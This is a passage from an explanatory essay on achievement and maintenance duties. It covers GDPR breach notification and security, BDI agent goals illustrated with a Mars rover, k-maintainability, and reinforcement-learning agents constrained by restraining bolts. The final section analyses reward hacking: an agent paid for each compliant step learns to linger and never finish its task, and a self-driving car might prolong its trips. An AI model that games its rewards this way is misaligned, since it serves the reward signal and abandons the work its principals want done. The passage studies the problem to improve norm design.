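The vaguer standard of "undue delay" is useful once the 72 hours have passed. The duty to notify persists, like the duty to pay an invoice, but it isn't open-ended, because every further day of silence can still be an undue delay. A notice sent after 72 hours complies with the article if it gives reasons for the delay and the controller could not feasibly have notified in time, but reasons alone are not enough.

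The exception works like a defeater in the logic of Governatori and colleagues, since it blocks the duty to notify without affecting anything else. The controller must still document the breach, and *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, describes this duty as independent of notification. Without that record, the authority could not check whether the controller was right to use the exception.

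### One breach, from theft to final report

Suppose that an intruder copies the patient files of a dental clinic in March 2026.

| Time | Event | Duty to notify |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 March, 03:00 | the intruder copies the files | none, because nobody at the clinic knows |
| Monday 9 March, 09:10 | a patient phones to say that a stranger seems to know about his dental treatment | none yet, but the clinic must investigate |
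| Tuesday 10 March, 14:20 | a technician finds the copying in the server logs | begins |
| Thursday 12 March, 16:00 | the clinic sends a first notice, without a count of the patients affected | met on time |
| Friday 13 March, 15:00 | the 72 hours end | |
| Friday 20 March, 11:00 | the clinic reports that the files covered 3,100 patients | supplementary information supplied |

The deadline falls at 15:00 because a 1971 EU regulation on time limits excludes the hour in which the triggering event happens. Weekends count, although the same regulation requires any period of two days or more to include at least two working days.

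The clinic reports the theft to the authority more than ten days after it happened, but still meets the deadline with almost a day to spare. Article 33 limits only the time between learning of the theft and reporting it, so the eight days before the clinic knew don't count toward the deadline.

Sending information in phases also limits the work the clinic has to do before the deadline, since the remaining information is due later, under the vaguer standard. If the first notice had to be complete, the technician would have to count the patients by Friday, perhaps instead of closing the hole the intruder came through.

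### Can a controller comply by not looking?

The secretary in the earlier example could escape her duty by never calling a meeting. Similarly, a clinic that never reads its server logs may escape its duty under Article 33, because the duty is triggered only when the clinic becomes aware of a breach.

The EDPB limits this in its guidelines. It considers a controller aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a first warning, the controller may carry out a short investigation before it counts as aware, but it must start investigating as soon as possible. If somebody sends the controller clear evidence, it is aware without an investigation. If the patient had forwarded an email from the stranger with his records attached, the clinic would have been aware on Monday morning. The 72 hours would have ended on Thursday at 10:00,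 and the notice that afternoon would have been six hours late.

The guidelines also state that the GDPR requires controllers to have measures in place to establish immediately whether a breach has occurred. A clinic that switches off its logs may therefore avoid the duty to notify, but it violates the duty of security, and the authority can penalise either failure separately. The maintenance obligation of security thus discourages controllers from avoiding the achievement obligation to notify by staying unaware of breaches.

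Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter 450,000 euros in December 2020. CookieLawInfo (2021) describes this as the first cross-border GDPR decision to fine a US technology firm. A bug in Twitter's Android app had made some users' protected tweets public. Twitter's Irish subsidiary was the controller, and the American parent was its processor. Staff at the parent had recognised the problem by 3 January 2019 but did not follow the internal procedure, and the subsidiary's data protection officer heard about it only on 7 January. The subsidiary notified the Commission the next day and argued that it had met the deadline. The Commission replied that the subsidiary should have known by 3 January at the latest, because a controller cannot excuse a delay by pointing to the failure of its arrangements with its processor.

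So the trigger depends partly on what the controller knows and partly on what it would have known if it had organised itself properly. This prevents a controller from delaying the deadline by staying ignorant, but makes the start of the 72 hours less certain. In *Comments on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, Mauricio Tavares complained to the EDPB that "aware" is a bit vague, and asked what counted as a "short" investigation and whether the controller had to prove when it became aware. These are fair questions, since a company that learns of a possible breach on Monday could count the 72 hours from Wednesday by calling the first two days an investigation.

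A processor must tell the controller about a breach "without undue delay", but Article 33 sets no limit in hours. Under the guidelines, the controller normally becomes aware of the breach only when the processor informs it, so the 72 hours normally start then. A controller that wants a firm limit on how long the processor can take has to write one into the contract.

Ignorance is still sometimes an excuse. If an intruder leaves no trace that a well-run clinic would find, the clinic has no duty to report the intrusion. This seems right, since nobody can report what they had no reasonable way of knowing.

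### How much security is enough?

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to take technical and organisational measures that ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk". Its examples include encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing of the measures. The duty has no deadline and ends only when the organisation stops handling personal data, so a clinic must protect its patients' files for as long as it keeps them.

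Without some other limit, security would be an open-ended optimization target, since another lock or another guard would always make the files a little safer. Article 32 limits the duty by listing what an organisation must take into account:

- the risk to people, both how likely harm is and how severe it would be;
- the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing;
- the state of the art, meaning what current technology can do;
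- the costs of implementation.

The risk mainly determines how much security is enough, so a clinic needs stronger protection than a club that keeps a list of its members' birthdays. Cost and the state of the art limit the effort required, so the clinic doesn't have to invent a new kind of encryption or pay for a measure that would hardly reduce the risk.

American negligence law has a formula for such a comparison. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that a theft of the clinic's files would do 200,000 euros of harm and has a 5% chance of happening each year. Requiring staff to confirm each login on their phones costs 1,000 euros a year and reduces the chance to 1%, which prevents 8,000 euros of expected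 harm. Round-the-clock monitoring costs another 30,000 euros and reduces the chance to 0.5%, which prevents only 1,000 euros more. Under Hand's test, the clinic has to introduce the login check but does not have to add the monitoring.

The GDPR contains no such formula, and the exposure of someone's medical history is hard to price. But the example shows why a duty without a deadline or a spending cap need not grow without limit. Each further measure must be worth its cost, and each usually prevents less harm than the one before.

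The earlier attempt to write a spending limit into a duty failed because a debtor who faced fees above the limit was in breach. Article 32 avoids this by letting cost affect what the duty requires. If monitoring is disproportionately expensive, security without it can still be "appropriate", and the clinic complies. But an organisation is not protected just because it has too little money. In its guidelines on Article 25, which lists the same considerations of cost and technology, the EDPB says that being unable to bear the costs is no excuse for not complying.

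The required level also changes over time. If monitoring becomes cheap enough to pass the comparison, or if intruders learn to get around the login check, the clinic has to do more, even though its files haven't changed. The owner of the draining bank account, by contrast, knew the threshold would still be zero next year.

Article 32 also does not require every organisation to take every measure on its list. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a May 2026 draft of amendments, would state explicitly that organisations need not pseudonymise data (replace names with codes) in all cases. Whether pseudonymisation is appropriate depends on the context, the kind of data and the other measures in place.

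### What a successful attack proves

On 15 July 2019, Bulgarian media reported that someone had broken into the National Revenue Agency's computer system. SCL's *CJEU rules that fear of a possible misuse of personal data* (2023) recounts that personal data about millions of people had ended up on the internet, and that many of them sued the agency for compensation because they feared someone would misuse it. Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the attack alone showed that the agency's security had been inadequate.

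In case C-340/21, decided on 14 December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a data breach does not by itself prove that the controller's security measures were inadequate. Article 32 of the GDPR requires a level of security appropriate to the risk, which implies that some risk will remain. The GDPR also lets a controller escape liability by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The Court reasoned that this defence would be pointless if every breach proved inadequate security. National courts therefore have to examine the measures themselves and compare them with the risks.

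The Court held that the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate and cannot avoid paying compensation merely because a third party carried out the attack. It also accepted that fear of misuse can itself count as damage, even if no misuse has happened.

For the logic of maintenance obligations, the ruling determines which condition has to hold at every moment. There are two candidates:

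- G(holds data → no breach)
- G(holds data → measures appropriate)

The Court adopted the equivalent of the second formula. On that reading, the clinic may have complied with Article 32 even though an intruder copied its files, and a clinic without passwords violates the article even if nobody breaks in. The formula still expresses a safety property, but nobody can identify a lapse from a log the way a bank identifies an overdraft. A court has to decide, often years later, whether the measures were appropriate on the day of the attack.

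### Obligations of means and of result

Civil lawyers describe this difference as one between obligations of result and obligations of means, a distinction the French jurist René Demogue drew in the 1920s. An obligation of result requires the debtor to produce a particular outcome, while an obligation of means requires only suitable care or effort. A carrier who promises to deliver a parcel has an obligation of result. A doctor normally has an obligation of means, because she owes her patient careful treatment but does not promise a cure.

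The distinction usually affects what each side has to prove. If a parcel never arrives, the customer only has to show that it is missing, and the carrier is liable unless, for example, an unforeseeable and unavoidable event prevented delivery. A patient who is still ill has to show that the doctor was careless.

Article 32 creates an obligation of means in this sense, except that under C-340/21 the controller must prove that it took enough care. French lawyers sometimes call such a duty a reinforced obligation of means. Reversing the burden of proof is reasonable here because the clinic knows how it protected its files and its patients cannot find out.

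An obligation of means can concern either achievement or maintenance:

| | Obligation of result | Obligation of means |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | deliver the cake before the wedding | make reasonable efforts to trace the owner of a lost wallet within a week |
| Maintenance | keep the account in credit for 30 days | keep security appropriate to the risk |

Article 33 is close to an obligation of result, because a clinic that spends three days drafting a notice but doesn't send it has not met the duty. However, the 72-hour limit applies only "where feasible", and the clinic may provide the required information in phases.

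An obligation of means bounds effort only if the law specifies how much effort is enough. The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, require a party who owes "best efforts" to make the efforts that a reasonable person of the same kind would make in the same circumstances, not every possible effort. For example, a tracer of lost wallets does not have to hire a detective if no reasonable tracer would.

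The disadvantage is that the agent may not know in advance where the limit is. A debtor can check that she has paid 500 euros, but the clinic has to predict what a court will consider appropriate. A cautious clinic may spend far more than the law requires.

### Do controllers report too little or too much?

Before the GDPR applied, most British companies had no duty to report a data breach within 72 hours. The security company Redscan obtained data on 182 breaches reported to the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection authority, in the year to April 2018. Companies took 60 days on average to discover a breach and another 21 days to report it. These figures show how much faster companies had to become under the new rule, but not how many have met it since. They also suggest that much of the delay comes before the 72 hours start.

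Breach notifications under the GDPR rose by an average of 66% compared with the law's first year, according to an analysis by the law firm Linklaters cited by CookieLawInfo. The increase could mean more breaches, better detection or a lower threshold for reporting, and it doesn't show how many notices arrived on time.

There is some direct evidence of over-reporting. James Dipple-Johnstone, then the deputy commissioner at the British authority, said in September 2018 that its breach line was receiving about 500 calls a week. About a third of the callers decided, after talking to staff, that their breach did not need reporting. He added that some organisations reported everything because they wanted to seem transparent or believed the law required it. These figures come from the law's first few months, when confusion was likely, and they cover calls rather than formal notices.

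The incentives favour reporting when in doubt. A controller that wrongly fails to report risks a fine of up to 10 million euros or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while under the EDPB's guidelines there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. With only three days to assess the risk, a cautious lawyer will advise the clinic to notify. Each unnecessary notice takes little effort, but the authority has to read all of them.

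### The proposal for 96 hours

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change Article 33 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to the European Parliament's summary, the deadline would rise to 96 hours, controllers would report only higher-risk incidents, and everyone would use a common template.

Neither change was law by early November 2026. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. DiarioSabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that the Council also wants 96 hours. The article stresses that the existing duties still apply. The Council rejected the Commission's plan for a single EU-wide entry point for incident reports. It wants one in each member state instead, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy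 concerns* (2026) explains.

Talks between the institutions cannot start until Parliament has its own position, according to Lexie White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. In early October, Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart. *Digital Omnibus*, an undated article from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament paused its negotiations because the largest group, the centre-right EPP, was split. National leaders had asked in March for an agreement by the end of 2026, which looks unlikely.

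The longer deadline would make little difference to the dental clinic, which would have until Saturday at 15:00 instead of Friday. The trigger would stay the same, so the eight days before anyone noticed the theft would still not count.

The higher threshold matters more because it would remove the duty to notify for some breaches altogether. Under the Council of the EU's May draft, a controller would have to notify the authority only if a breach was likely to create a high risk, which is already the test for informing the people affected. This would reduce over-reporting, but the authority would no longer hear about breaches of moderate risk. The controller would decide which breaches those were, with the help of a common list of high-risk circumstances. It would still have to investigate, assess and document every breach, so it would save only the work of sending a notice.

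## A rover that must keep its battery charged

Clinic staff can work out what a duty of security requires as they go along, but an autonomous program needs its duties stated as goals, with conditions it can check while it runs. Researchers often use the example of a Mars rover, which is too far from Earth for anyone to steer minute by minute. The rover has an achievement goal, to perform an experiment, and a maintenance goal, to keep a minimum battery charge.

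Many programs of this kind follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) defines beliefs as the agent's picture of the world, which may be partial or wrong, desires as the states it aims at, and intentions as what it has decided to pursue. The rover might believe that its charge is 42%, desire an analysis of a certain rock, and intend to drill into that rock this morning.

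Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008) point out in *Goals in Agent Systems* that the "eventually" and "always" formulas Governatori suggested for the two kinds of obligation also fit the two kinds of goal. They add that a goal differs from a description of good behaviour because the agent puts effort into bringing it about. For a bounded duty, the program must therefore also specify when that effort stops.

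### The life of an achievement goal

Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, give an achievement goal three conditions. For the rover's experiment they could be:

- Context: it is daylight. The rover does not consider the goal before then.
- Success condition: the rover has analysed the rock.
- Failure condition: dusk has come and the rover has not analysed the rock.

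The rover may leave an adopted goal suspended while it does something more urgent. Once the goal is active, the rover looks for a plan and carries it out. If the plan ends without success, the rover looks for another. For example, if it loses its drilled sample, it might try its thermal camera instead. The rover drops the goal as soon as it believes that the success or failure condition is true.

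The failure condition serves as a deadline here. If it could never become true, the rover would keep making plans for as long as it could act. Dropping the goal ends only the rover's effort. If mission control still wants the analysis the next day, the obligation remains, and somebody has to turn it into a new goal.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues also describe a "perform" goal, which only requires the agent to complete a plan. A rover whose goal is to run its drilling routine has finished when the routine has run, even if the drill brought up nothing. This goal resembles the duty to spend one evening raising money, but it limits effort less strictly, because the rover starts again whenever the routine stops before it is complete.

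The rover could also keep track of what a goal has used up. In an example from Harland and colleagues, a rover has finished the first of several tasks and used one drill bit, 40 units of memory and 150 seconds. By their formulas, that is between 29% and 50% of what the whole exploration will take, depending on which plans the rover chooses later. They warn that an agent can use a lot and make little progress. A designer could still use such a count to cap the effort, with a failure condition like "the experiment has used five drill bits", but would have to choose the number.

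### When may an agent give up?

In 1990 Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined a "persistent goal", which an agent keeps until it believes that it has succeeded or that it never will. They called this commitment fanatical. They also defined a milder version, in which the agent may drop the goal once it no longer believes some stated reason for having it. A year later Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff distinguished three commitment strategies, called blind, single-minded and open-minded.

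| What happens | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rover believes it has analysed the rock | stops | stops | stops |
| The rover believes its instruments are broken beyond repair | continues | stops | stops |
| Mission control loses interest, and the rover no longer desires the analysis | continues | continues | stops |

None of these strategies accounts for the resources that each attempt uses. A single-minded rover has no reason to stop even if it needs a hundred more attempts, as long as it believes the hundredth will work. Cohen and Levesque's milder version can make the rover respect a limit, but the designer has to include that limit in the stated reason, such as "the experiment is worth doing while three drill bits remain".

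An agent that constantly checks these conditions gets less done, while one that rarely checks may pursue a pointless goal for hours. *Réseaux de radio cognitive* (2014), a French thesis on radio networks, reports David Kinny and Michael Georgeff's finding that bold agents did better than cautious ones when the world changed slowly and worse when it changed fast.

Designers have applied these ideas to agents built on language models. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends letting the model generate plans while explicit rules determine which goals the agent adopts, whether circumstances still support those goals and how often it may re-plan. The software-engineering agents in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) drop the goal of fixing a bug when the bug turns out to be invalid.

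### Waiting for the charge to fall

A maintenance goal needs more parts, because success at one moment does not finish it. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals* (2010), give it six. The rover's version below adapts an example from Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith (2015), in *Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals*:

- Condition to maintain: the charge is at least 30%.
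- Prediction mechanism: a procedure that forecasts whether the charge will fall below 30%.
- Recovery goal, for when the charge is already too low: stop and recharge to 50%.
- Preventive goal, for when the rover predicts that the charge will be too low: work more slowly.
- Success condition: the rover has explored both the rock and a nearby canyon.
- Failure condition: the battery has broken down.

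The recovery goal and the preventive goal are both achievement goals. The maintenance goal only monitors the battery, starts one of them when necessary, and then resumes monitoring. Each recovery has a clear end, but nothing limits how many recoveries there will be.

"Success" has an unusual meaning in this list. Exploring the canyon makes the battery's charge irrelevant, but it is not the reason the rover keeps the battery charged. The success condition therefore works like the end date of a maintenance obligation. It is optional, and the 2010 paper notes that an agent might never drop such a goal.

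An end condition can also get further away as the agent works. In the 2015 example, the rover has explored the rock but not the canyon, so it estimates that the maintenance goal is 50% of the way to becoming irrelevant. It then finds four targets in the canyon and adds them to the success condition, so it has dealt with only one item out of five and the estimate falls to 20%. A rover that keeps finding interesting rocks will have to keep its battery charged indefinitely, even though its goal always has an end condition.

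In the reactive version, the agent does nothing until the condition fails. According to *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012), almost all BDI platforms of the time offered only this version. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues write it as G(¬charged → F charged), or "whenever the battery is not charged, it eventually will be".

This formula is much weaker than "always charged". It is equivalent to GF charged, "at every moment, the battery will be charged now or later", which is a liveness property. A rover that has sat at 20% for a week has not yet violated it. Like the seller's undated duty to hand over a receipt, the reactive version sets no time limit, so the recovery goal needs its own deadline.

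Programmers usually write reactions of this kind as rules that belong to no particular goal. Bordini and Hübner (2026), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, instead place them inside the plan for a goal. A rule for avoiding steep slopes on the way to the canyon could then belong to the goal of reaching the canyon and end when that goal does. They implemented this in two agent languages, Jason and ASTRA, and report that it runs efficiently.

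### Acting before the charge falls

A purely reactive rover acts only after its charge has fallen too low, which is dangerous if a flat battery would leave it unable to recharge. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues more generally that an agent without proactive behaviour risks exhausting its resources. A proactive rover acts when it predicts a shortfall.

Suppose the rover starts work at 9:00 with a charge of 42%. Its experiment takes four hours at full speed, and dusk is at 16:30. The solar panels add 8 percentage points an hour, while work uses 16 points an hour at full speed and 8 at half speed. The charge therefore falls by 8 points an hour at full speed, stays level at half speed and rises by 8 points an hour when the rover stops. Every hour, the rover checks its battery and predicts the charge, assuming it will continue at full speed.

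| Version | What the rover does | Lowest charge at a check | Experiment finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | full speed until 11:00, recharges until 14:00, then full speed | 26% | 16:00 |
| Looks one hour ahead | full speed until 10:00, then half speed | 34% | 16:00 |
| Looks two hours ahead | half speed all day | 42% | would need until 17:00 |

If the rover looks one hour ahead, it avoids the shortfall without losing any time, but if it looks two hours ahead, it slows down at once and misses the deadline for the experiment. The minimum charge is 30% in all three versions, so the duty to maintain has the same content and only the length of the prediction differs.

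The crude forecast partly explains this result. A rover that also predicted when its work would end could return to full speed for the last stretch, and both proactive versions would then finish at 15:30 with exactly 30% charge. But Harland and colleagues expect any real prediction mechanism to be somewhat unreliable and limited in how far ahead it can predict.

A household robot in *Two ways to make your robot proactive* (2022) shows the same effect. The robot rates how desirable each state of the house is and compares the present state with those it predicts. While its owner eats breakfast, the present state scores a perfect 1.0, and the robot finds nothing to do. The state predicted one step ahead scores 0.6 because there will be dirty dishes, which gives the robot a reason to act. According to the paper, the outcome depends heavily on how many steps ahead the robot looks.

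Prevention can also create further duties. In their 2015 paper, Thangarajah and colleagues suppose that recharging the rover uses some computer memory. The rover could pause its other goals to free the memory when it needs to recharge, or it could adopt a second maintenance goal of keeping enough memory free at all times. The second goal is sensible, but it has drawbacks of its own and may need further goals to protect it.

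### A small risk at every step

So far the rover's prediction has been a plain yes or no. Suppose instead that the charge has a 1% risk of falling below the minimum at each step, independent of the other steps. If the risk per step is p, the chance of completing n steps without a lapse is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For 100 steps at 1%, this is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%.

| Risk per step | Chance of no lapse in 100 steps | Chance of no lapse in 1,000 steps |
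|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

The chance never reaches 100% while any risk remains, so an agent that wants to maximize it always has a reason to do more, even though the charge it must keep is a modest 30%. But the gains shrink. Over 100 steps, the first tenfold cut in risk adds 54 percentage points, the second adds between 8 and 9, and the third adds less than 1. An agent that weighed these gains against what it gave up for them would stop somewhere, as the clinic could stop once a further security measure cost more than the harm it prevented. An agent that gives the battery lexicographic priority over its experiments would not stop, because no amount of lost science could outweigh even a tiny gain in safety.

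The 2010 definition avoids this because its prediction mechanism gives only a yes or no on whether the condition will fail. If the forecast is a probability, the designer has to choose a cut-off for what counts as a yes. With a cut-off of 5% and a risk of 1% per step, a rover that looks five steps ahead calculates a risk of 4.9% and carries on. If it looks six steps ahead, it calculates 5.9% and takes precautions. The cut-off is a bound on result because it specifies how much safety is enough, but what the rover must do to meet it depends on how far ahead the rover looks.

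An end date matters even more here than it did for the bank account. If the duty has no end, any constant risk makes a lapse certain eventually. To have a good chance of never failing, the agent must keep reducing the risk. For example, if the risk were 1% in the first year and halved every year after, the chance of never lapsing would be about 98%.

With an achievement goal, by contrast, repeated attempts help, because one success is enough. If each attempt at the experiment has an even chance of success, seven attempts give the rover a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Even after a success, the rover may still assign some probability to having failed.

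### Restoring the condition within a set number of steps

"Always" is too strict a standard for many maintenance duties. In *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, Baral, Eiter and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent who has to keep an inbox empty. New messages arrive all the time, so the inbox cannot always be empty. The weaker GF formula from the reactive version is still too strict if customers send messages faster than anyone could answer them. Similarly, we would not say that a cleaner fails to keep a room clean if people keep sending her away because they are using it.

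Their alternative, k-maintainability, asks what the agent could do if it were left alone for a while. It separates the agent's actions from events in the environment, which ordinary temporal formulas do not do. A control is a rule that assigns an action to each state. It k-maintains a set of desired states if it meets this test:

- Take any state that the system can reach while the agent follows the control and the environment interferes.
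- If the environment then leaves the agent alone for k steps, the control brings the system to a desired state within those k steps.

Baral and colleagues' formula requires that, at every moment, either a disturbance or a desired state occur within k steps. A new disturbance restarts the count. This is a safety property, so a finite record of k undisturbed steps without a desired state proves a breach. In effect, k is a deadline for each recovery, and it closes the gap in the reactive version.

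Baral and colleagues analyze a system with two buffers that hold three items each. Items arrive in the first buffer, and the agent moves them one at a time to the second, where it processes them. Its goal is to keep the first buffer empty. In the worst case both buffers are full, so the agent has to process three items to make room and move three across. This takes six steps, so the goal is 6-maintainable. If both buffers have to be empty, the agent must also process the last three items, which brings the total to nine steps.

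This standard limits the result the agent owes. The agent must be able to restore the condition within k undisturbed steps, but it need not guarantee that the condition never fails. The standard partly resembles an obligation of means, because Baral and colleagues want to distinguish an agent that does its best and is thwarted from one that "really does not even try".

The number k limits the steps in each recovery but not the number of recoveries. If disturbances come too often, the agent therefore complies even though the inbox is never empty, which does not help the customers. The definition also lets the agent cause lapses itself. A rover that ran its battery down every day for no reason would pass the test if it recharged within k steps each time.

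The test covers every state the system can reach, so one possible lapse that the agent cannot repair is enough to fail it. If a dust storm could drain the battery completely and leave the rover dead, no control maintains the charge for any k. A designer would then have to show that the storm cannot happen, or settle for a goal that does not cover it.

Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland (2000), in *Maintainability*, introduced the idea as a weaker requirement than "stabilizability", which requires the system to keep returning to a desired state whatever the environment does. They offered a proof that every stabilizable system is also maintainable. The later paper corrects this, because a system may depend on the environment for its recovery. When only the wind can clean a rover's solar panels, and the wind always returns, the rover will always recharge eventually. But it cannot restore its charge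 by its own actions, however long the environment doesn't interfere.

Nakamura and colleagues also define a standard between the two, in which the agent must reach a desired state within k steps even if up to l of those steps are disturbances. They suggest using k to limit how often disturbances occur. If recovery takes at most six steps of ten seconds each, the operator of the two buffers could admit one new item a minute, and the agent would always have time to recover. The woman with the hourly requests for help could not control how often her duty arose.

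Finding a suitable control is fairly easy if the designer can list all the states. Baral and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the system, and linear if k is small and fixed. If the designer instead describes the states with variables, the worst case takes exponential time. Just 20 yes-or-no variables give about a million states. *Reactive Maintenance Policies over Equalized States* extends the notion to agents that perform several actions at once and plan sequences of them.

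### Promising another agent to keep something going

An agent can drop a private goal without wronging anyone, but a promise to maintain something gives another agent a claim. *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2021) defines a maintenance commitment with five parts: a debtor, a creditor, a condition that activates the commitment, a condition to maintain, and a discharge condition that ends it. For example, a gardener might commit to keeping a customer's lawn green until the end of the year if the customer pays.

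Earlier researchers treated such promises as commitments to make an "always" formula true. Telang and colleagues object that this does not fit the lawn, which may turn brown in a dry week and recover after watering. In their definition, maintaining a condition includes restoring it after it fails.

Their main example concerns an airline and the manufacturer of its engines. The airline commits to paying if the manufacturer commits to keeping an engine running until the contract expires. The manufacturer makes that commitment, adopts a maintenance goal and receives its money. When the engine later stops, the maintenance goal becomes active and the manufacturer adopts an achievement goal of repairing the engine. After the repair, it goes back to monitoring. The commitment remains in force throughout, and the manufacturer never violates it.

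The duty ends when the contract expires, or earlier if the airline releases the manufacturer, but the commitment does not limit how long the engine may stand still. In Telang and colleagues' life cycle, a commitment is violated only if the condition is false and the debtor predicts it will stay false. A manufacturer that honestly expects to repair the engine at some point is therefore not in breach.

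Telang and colleagues prove that a commitment never stays in the repair stage forever, assuming that every agent acts on its goals and that no goal or commitment repeats the same cycle endlessly. But the proof gives no maximum length for a repair, and they leave the explicit representation of time to future work. An airline that needs its engine back within two days would have to add an achievement obligation with that deadline, triggered each time the engine stops.

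## Learning agents rewarded for compliance or punished for violation

The rover's designer writes down its goals and the conditions for dropping them. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward, so a duty can influence it only through numerical rewards and penalties. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) proposed attaching these to temporal formulas. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapted the method to norms, including achievement and maintenance obligations. It found that an agent rewarded for complying may never finish its work, and that punishing violations removes the incentive to leave the work unfinished.

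The test world, the Travelling Merchant, is a small map with a home on one side and a market on the other. The agent is a merchant that earns points for gathering wood from trees and ore from rocks, and for unloading them at the market. Bandits attack it in dangerous areas, where it can fight, hand over its goods or try to escape, though escape always fails in these tests. Without norms, the merchant learns to take the route with the most resources and fight the bandits on the way.

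### How a formula becomes a reward

A reinforcement learning agent repeatedly observes the state of its world, chooses an action and receives a reward, which can be negative. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value, where

V = R<sub>0</sub> + γR<sub>1</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>R<sub>2</sub> + …

R<sub>t</sub> is the reward t steps from now, and the discount factor γ (gamma) makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 100 points that arrives in ten steps is worth 100 × 0.9<sup>10</sup> now, or about 35 points.

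De Giacomo and colleagues named the restraining bolt after a device in *Star Wars* that keeps droids obedient. Their bolt is a set of temporal formulas, each with a reward that the agent receives when the formula is true of the history so far. In one of their examples, a robot at a party must serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and must not serve alcohol to minors. The robot earns its ordinary rewards for deliveries, while the bolt keeps track of the guests' ages and what each guest has received.

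The bolt follows each formula with an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads the history one step at a time. The automaton is in an "accepting" state exactly when the history so far satisfies the formula. Take the formula for a merchant that was at home and then failed to reach the market before sundown. Three states are enough:

- Idle: no visit to the market is due. If the merchant is at home before sundown, the automaton moves to "pending".
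- Pending: the merchant still has to reach the market. If it gets there before sundown, the automaton returns to "idle". If the sun goes down first, the automaton moves to "breached".
- Breached: the formula is true, and no later event can make it false. This is the only accepting state.

The agent observes the automaton's state along with the map because its policy depends only on the present state, and whether it should stop for another load of ore may depend on whether it still has to visit the market.

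Neufeld and colleagues give two formulas for each kind of obligation. Written with "until", they are:

| | Compliance specification | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | G(trigger → ¬(¬result U deadline)) | F(trigger ∧ (¬result U deadline)) |
| Maintenance | G(trigger → ¬(¬deadline U ¬condition)) | F(trigger ∧ (¬deadline U ¬condition)) |

Each violation specification is the negation of the compliance specification beside it. Under these formulas, a merchant that reaches the market exactly at sundown is late, and a maintenance obligation is violated if its condition fails exactly at the deadline.

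### Paid to linger

Each of these formulas is either true or false on a finite history. "Always in credit", which stayed undecided in the bank account example until the overdraft, is true here of any history without an overdraft. A bolt that rewards a compliance specification therefore gives the agent a reward at every step without a breach, even when no duty is in force. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language account by Ciabattoni and Neufeld, gives the example of a rule that vehicles must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. A self-driving car would earn a reward whenever no pedestrians were there, so it might learn to prolong its trip instead of reaching its destination.

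Neufeld and colleagues work through a small case with numbers. The merchant starts in a dangerous area, with a rock and a tree ahead. It earns 50 points for gathering a resource and another 100 for unloading it at the market. A norm forbids taking wood, and the bolt pays r points for every step on which the merchant complies. They compare three policies:

- Obey: the merchant fights its way out, gathers only ore and reaches the market. V = 50γ<sup>2</sup> + 100γ<sup>10</sup> + r(1 + γ + … + γ<sup>9</sup>)
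- Take the wood: the merchant gathers both resources and loses one payment. V = 50γ<sup>2</sup> + 50γ<sup>4</sup> + 200γ<sup>10</sup> + r(1 + γ + … + γ<sup>9</sup>) − rγ<sup>4</sup>
- Linger: the merchant keeps trying to escape from the bandits until 15 failed attempts end the game with a penalty of 50 points. V = r(1 + γ + … + γ<sup>14</sup>) − 50γ<sup>15</sup>

Obeying is worth more than taking the wood only if r > 50 + 100γ<sup>6</sup>. With a discount factor of 0.9, r has to exceed about 103.1. Obeying is worth more than lingering only if

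r < (50 + 100γ<sup>8</sup> + 50γ<sup>13</sup>) / (γ<sup>8</sup>(1 + γ + γ<sup>2</sup> + γ<sup>3</sup> + γ<sup>4</sup>)),

which comes to about 60.0. No reward is both above 103.1 and below 60.0.

| Reward per step | Value of obeying | Value of taking the wood | Value of lingering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 401 | 436 | 387 |
| 80 | 596 | 612 | 625 |
| 110 | 792 | 787 | 863 |

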